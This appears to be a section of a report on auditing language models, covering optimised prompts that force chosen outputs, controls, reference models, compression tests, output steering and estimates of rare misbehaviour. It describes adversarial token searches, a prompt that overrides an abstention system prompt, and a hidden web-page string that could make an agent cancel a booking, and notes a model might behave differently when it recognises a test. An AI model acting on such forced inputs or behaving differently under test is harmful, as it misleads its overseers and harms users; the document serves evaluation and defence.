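A prompt that asks for a copy has to contain the target. The objection is more serious if short prompts without the target also work. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested this for single tokens in *What's the Magic Word?*. They put up to ten optimised tokens before Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and tried to make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. On three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the model's 75 top-ranked tokens. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough for some of the lowest-ranked tokens.

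These rates are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer. A prompt of $k$ tokens cannot produce the desired output if, at any position,

$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\gamma$$

Here $Y_\perp$ is the part of the layer's output that comes from the fixed passage alone and points away from the desired output. The number $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the size of the embeddings. The right-hand side grows with $k$, so longer prompts can reach more outputs.

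Whole sentences are harder to force than single tokens, and random strings are harder still, as Cherepanova and Zou's success rates showed. So the objection is too strong if it is applied to every output. But the outputs that worry auditors are mostly ordinary sentences, which are easier to force than random strings. Jiang and Haghtalab draw a similar lesson from their proof about continuous inputs, and urge caution about judging a model's safety from its responses to inputs far from normal use.

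### What one input adds to the rate

The measure of disposition defined earlier, an average over the inputs in use, is also the rate of the behaviour. Written as a sum, with $D(x)$ as the chance that an input in use is $x$, it is

$$\text{rate} = \sum_x D(x)\, P(Y \mid x)$$

An input matters to this sum only if both factors are large enough. The table uses invented figures for the museum's assistant.

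| Input | Share of questions | Chance of false closing day | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| notice}} Sundays shut =museum ofthe | $10^{-48}$ | 0.82 | $8 \times 10^{-49}$ |
| Questions like "Can I bring my kids this weekend?" | 0.001 | 0.03 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All other questions | 0.999 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The total is about 31 false replies per million questions, nearly all to a kind of question the model answers correctly 97% of the time. Blocking the nonsense string would leave the total unchanged to more than forty decimal places. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find instances of a behaviour that are too rare ever to come up, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input.

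The string could still be a useful lead if whatever makes it work also affects the model's answers to questions that people ask. Most of the checks below test whether it does.

### Running the search on other targets

An auditor can run the same search, with the same prompt length and computing budget, on target outputs that raise no suspicion. If the search forces these just as easily, its success in forcing the worrying output is no evidence of a fault in the model.

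Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a calibrated test. They want to know whether a model has memorised a text, so their controls are similar texts that it cannot have seen. If $s$ is the score of the suspected text and $W_1, \dots, W_N$ are the scores of the controls, they compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : W_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

If the suspected text were another control, its score would be equally likely to have any rank, so a $\hat p$ of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The museum's auditor could write 99 other false sentences about the museum and run the search on each. If two of them scored at least as high as "The museum is closed on Sundays.", $\hat p$ would be 0.03.

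The controls have to match the target closely. "The museum is closed on Mondays" would be a poor choice, because many museums do close on Mondays and any language model can easily produce the sentence. Length matters too, because short text is easier to produce without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues gave a model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.8% of passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be due to predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The museum sentence has about seven tokens, so it is closer to the doubtful 10-token case.

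A target can pass this test and still hardly ever appear. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the control. They set the threshold for a 50-token passage at a probability of $10^{-21}$ because no passage from the later novel scored higher. Only 12.3% of the book was probable enough to appear reliably within 100,000 attempts. The comparison therefore provides good evidence about what the weights contain but little evidence about what the model will write.

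### Running the search on a reference model

A control target can't rule out that the worrying sentence is unusually easy to force from every model. To check that, the auditor needs to repeat the whole search on a reference model. Testing only the recovered string on the reference model isn't a fair comparison, because the search tuned that string to the suspect model. The string will tend to do worse on any other model, including one with the same fault.

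An auditor can also use the control sentences and the reference model together. Suppose the best log-likelihood on the suspect assistant is −0.2 for the worrying sentence and −1.5 on average for the control sentences, while the corresponding values on the reference model are −0.3 and −1.6. The worrying sentence scores 1.3 higher than the control average in both models, so the suspected fault explains none of the difference.

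There is some direct evidence that this kind of comparison can detect a difference between models. Cherepanova and Zou's search forced fewer sentences about Harry Potter from a model fine-tuned to forget the books than from the original model. Haselhorst and colleagues compared activations instead of repeating a search. They scored the same pool of prompts on every suspect model, so prompts related to one model's hidden behaviour served as controls for the others. This design would also suit input searches.

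A null result from the reference model makes the string useless as evidence, but the suspect assistant may still give the false reply to 3% of weekend questions.

### The compression test

The length of the prompt seems to offer a check that needs no second model. If a few tokens produce a much longer text, most of the information must have come from the model. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this to define memorisation. For a target $y$, let $x^*$ be the shortest prompt whose greedy completion is exactly $y$. The adversarial compression ratio is

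$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where the bars count tokens. They count a training text as memorised if its ratio is above one. Their program starts GCG with five random tokens, tries again with one token fewer after each success, and adds five after a failure.

One test used a program that searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text. It never found a prompt shorter than the text for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it found shorter prompts for nearly half of a set of famous quotations. Replacing GCG, the program's optimiser, with random search gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one optimiser.

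Cooper and colleagues later found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 was trained. This counterexample shows that a ratio above one is not proof of memorization, but it is weaker than it sounds. The prompt contains many of the remark's own words and is only one token shorter. They also relaxed the definition of success to an average probability of 0.9 per token, which for 23 tokens guarantees a probability of only about 9% for the whole remark. They suggest adding a penalty for every word the prompt shares with the target, but have not tested this.

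Even a perfect compression test would measure what a model has stored, which can differ from what it tends to do. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave a chat model a system prompt telling it to abstain from famous quotations, and it declined to give one when asked normally. A few optimised tokens made it produce the quotation. It took nearly as few tokens as it had without the system prompt, so the compression ratio barely changed. The test is even less useful for a short, predictable target like the museum sentence, because three keywords might be enough to produce it in any competent model.

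### Rewording the input and running it again

If a found input is readable, the auditor can paraphrase it and check whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the behaviour depends on the input's meaning. Otherwise, it may depend on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests that chat models usually refuse, and estimated how often each version drew an unwanted reply. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about five in a trillion to more than one in a thousand.

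One failed paraphrase therefore proves little. The auditor needs the average result over many paraphrases, weighted by how often people use each wording. This average is a small part of the rate formula. Angell and colleagues reworded normal requests, so their results don't show how rewording an optimised input affects the output. An unreadable string has no obvious paraphrases, so the auditor would have to guess what it means and would then be testing that guess instead of the string.

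An auditor can also try the input on unrelated models. If it works on all of them, it probably relies on something all language models have learned, such as the link between "shut" and "closed". Melamed and colleagues' garbled prompts, many of which worked on other companies' models, are an example. Security researchers treat this transfer as a sign of a strong attack, but for an auditor it often means the result reveals little about the particular model. Transfer could also mean that the models share a fault, so the auditor should check whether ordinary questions produce the behaviour in them too.

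Repeating the test rules out simpler mistakes. A single bad reply may be a one-in-a-thousand draw, and the result of a single search may depend on its starting point. The program also sometimes reports success when the prompt doesn't work. The published code for the compression test checks each token of the target while supplying the correct tokens before it, and stops as soon as every target token is the model's most likely choice. Tiny numerical differences can then change a token when the model generates the text on its own. In 16 runs, Cooper and colleagues found 11 prompts that the code had marked as successful but did not reproduce the target.

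### Searching for unlikely replies

All these checks are ways to get evidence from an input that may never occur. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino instead keep the inputs realistic and look for unlikely replies to them. An auditor model reads a one-sentence description of a behaviour, invents 100 scenarios, and plays the user for three turns in each. A judge model rates how strongly the behaviour appears, and gives a lower rating if the user asked for it.

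Their system pushes the audited model toward the behaviour in two ways. First, the auditor model revises its opening message and strategy based on how earlier conversations scored. Second, the program changes how it samples the audited model's replies. At each step it computes the model's normal next-token probabilities and a second set under a system prompt that asks for the behaviour. It then samples from a combination that favours tokens probable under both, excluding any token whose normal probability is below a set floor.

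These two changes produced the scores of 66% (revised inputs) and 99.5% (reweighted outputs) at the start of the report, compared with 51% for the best of eight ordinary attempts. The scores are the judge's average ratings for one behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, not the share of conversations in which the model misbehaves. Across four models and eight behaviours, the full system beat the ordinary pipeline in 30 of 32 cases.

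Searching outputs may do so well because many ordinary questions each have a small chance of a bad reply. If so, the search only has to pick out a reply that the model could already give. An input search has to find new text that makes the reply likely, and plausible text of that kind may not exist. Output steering also uses the model's own knowledge of what the behaviour looks like.

The floor keeps each token plausible, but it doesn't make the reply common. In an invented reply of 50 tokens, the first might have a probability of 0.02 and the others 0.9 each. The average is 0.88, which looks very natural, yet ordinary sampling would choose that first token only once in fifty times. If three tokens had a probability of 0.02, sampling would choose all three only once in 125,000 times. One of Skapars and Manino's harmless tests was whether a model would bring up goblins for no reason. Asked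 for a rigorous account of why food browns, a three-billion-parameter Llama model compared the chemistry to the social life of a goblin tribe, with an average token probability of 74%. It seems very unlikely that the model would often give this answer in ordinary use.

The audited models all have three or four billion parameters, and Skapars and Manino concede that some scenarios are contrived. A more capable model might recognise the test and behave differently. The auditor model also can't test scenarios it doesn't generate.

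### Estimating rates too small to count

An auditor can also use steered samples to estimate how often the unsteered model gives bad replies, by correcting for the steering. Angell and colleagues steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, sample its replies, and apply the importance-sampling correction described earlier for prompts, so that a bad reply counts for less the more the steering raised its probability. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of about one in ten thousand from 500 replies. The same correction should work for replies from *BLOOM-WILT*, but that method's floor excludes some replies completely, so the result would be a lower bound.

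Wu and Hilton apply the idea to inputs. They use GCG-style swaps to sample inputs that favour a chosen output token, then weight each input by its probability under a fixed distribution, so nonsense strings get negligible weight. This turns the search into a way to estimate the sum in the rate formula. On transformers of one to four layers, the method beat plain sampling for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and usually beat methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that treating uncorrelated activations as independent tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

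Another approach estimates how often a rare event occurs by splitting it into steps. If one prompt in ten leads to a reply of over 500 tokens, and one in ten of those prompts leads to a reply of over 2,000, then one prompt in a hundred leads to a reply of over 2,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, chain such steps to estimate how often models ramble or repeat themselves, using as few as 200 queries. Their method needs only the models' replies, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generate prompts by turning random vectors into tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they used another model's vocabulary. They describe the results as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates in deployment.

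Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a sample of queries. Let $p_n$ be the probability of the behaviour that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit a straight line to the riskiest ten queries in a test:

$$-\log(-\log p_n) = c + d \log n$$

Suppose $p_n$ is 0.1% for one question in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. Then $-\log p_n$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the line predicts that it will fall by a third again with every further tenfold increase. At one question in 100,000 it would be 2.05, which corresponds to a probability of 13%. The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, and ten queries are few for fitting a line.

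Developers with access to real conversations can estimate the rate more directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed. The worst prediction was off by a factor of 21, and most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded.

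That study set its detection threshold for new behaviours at about 0.003%, close to the museum's 31 in a million. For much rarer behaviours, an auditor has to use the weighted or extrapolated estimates.

### When somebody chooses the input on purpose

The rate formula assumes a given distribution of inputs, but an adversary doesn't draw from it. Someone who has the nonsense string can type it every time, so $D(x)$ is one in their conversations. Wu and Hilton start from the concern that inputs that are very rare today can become common when circumstances change, especially if an attacker changes them. In that case, a forced response matters even if the model has no disposition to give it, and the auditor needs to know how much effort an attacker needs to find an input and how reliably that input works.

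How much a forced response matters also depends on what the output does. A visitor who forces the museum's assistant to print a false closing day gains little beyond a misleading screenshot, and could have typed the sentence themselves. But if the assistant can cancel bookings and reads web pages written by strangers, a string hidden in a page could force it to cancel a visitor's booking. That would harm the visitor even though nobody would normally type the string.

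The two problems also need different remedies. A gibberish filter might stop the hidden string but wouldn't fix the answers to weekend questions. Correcting the opening hours would fix those answers, but the hidden string would still work.
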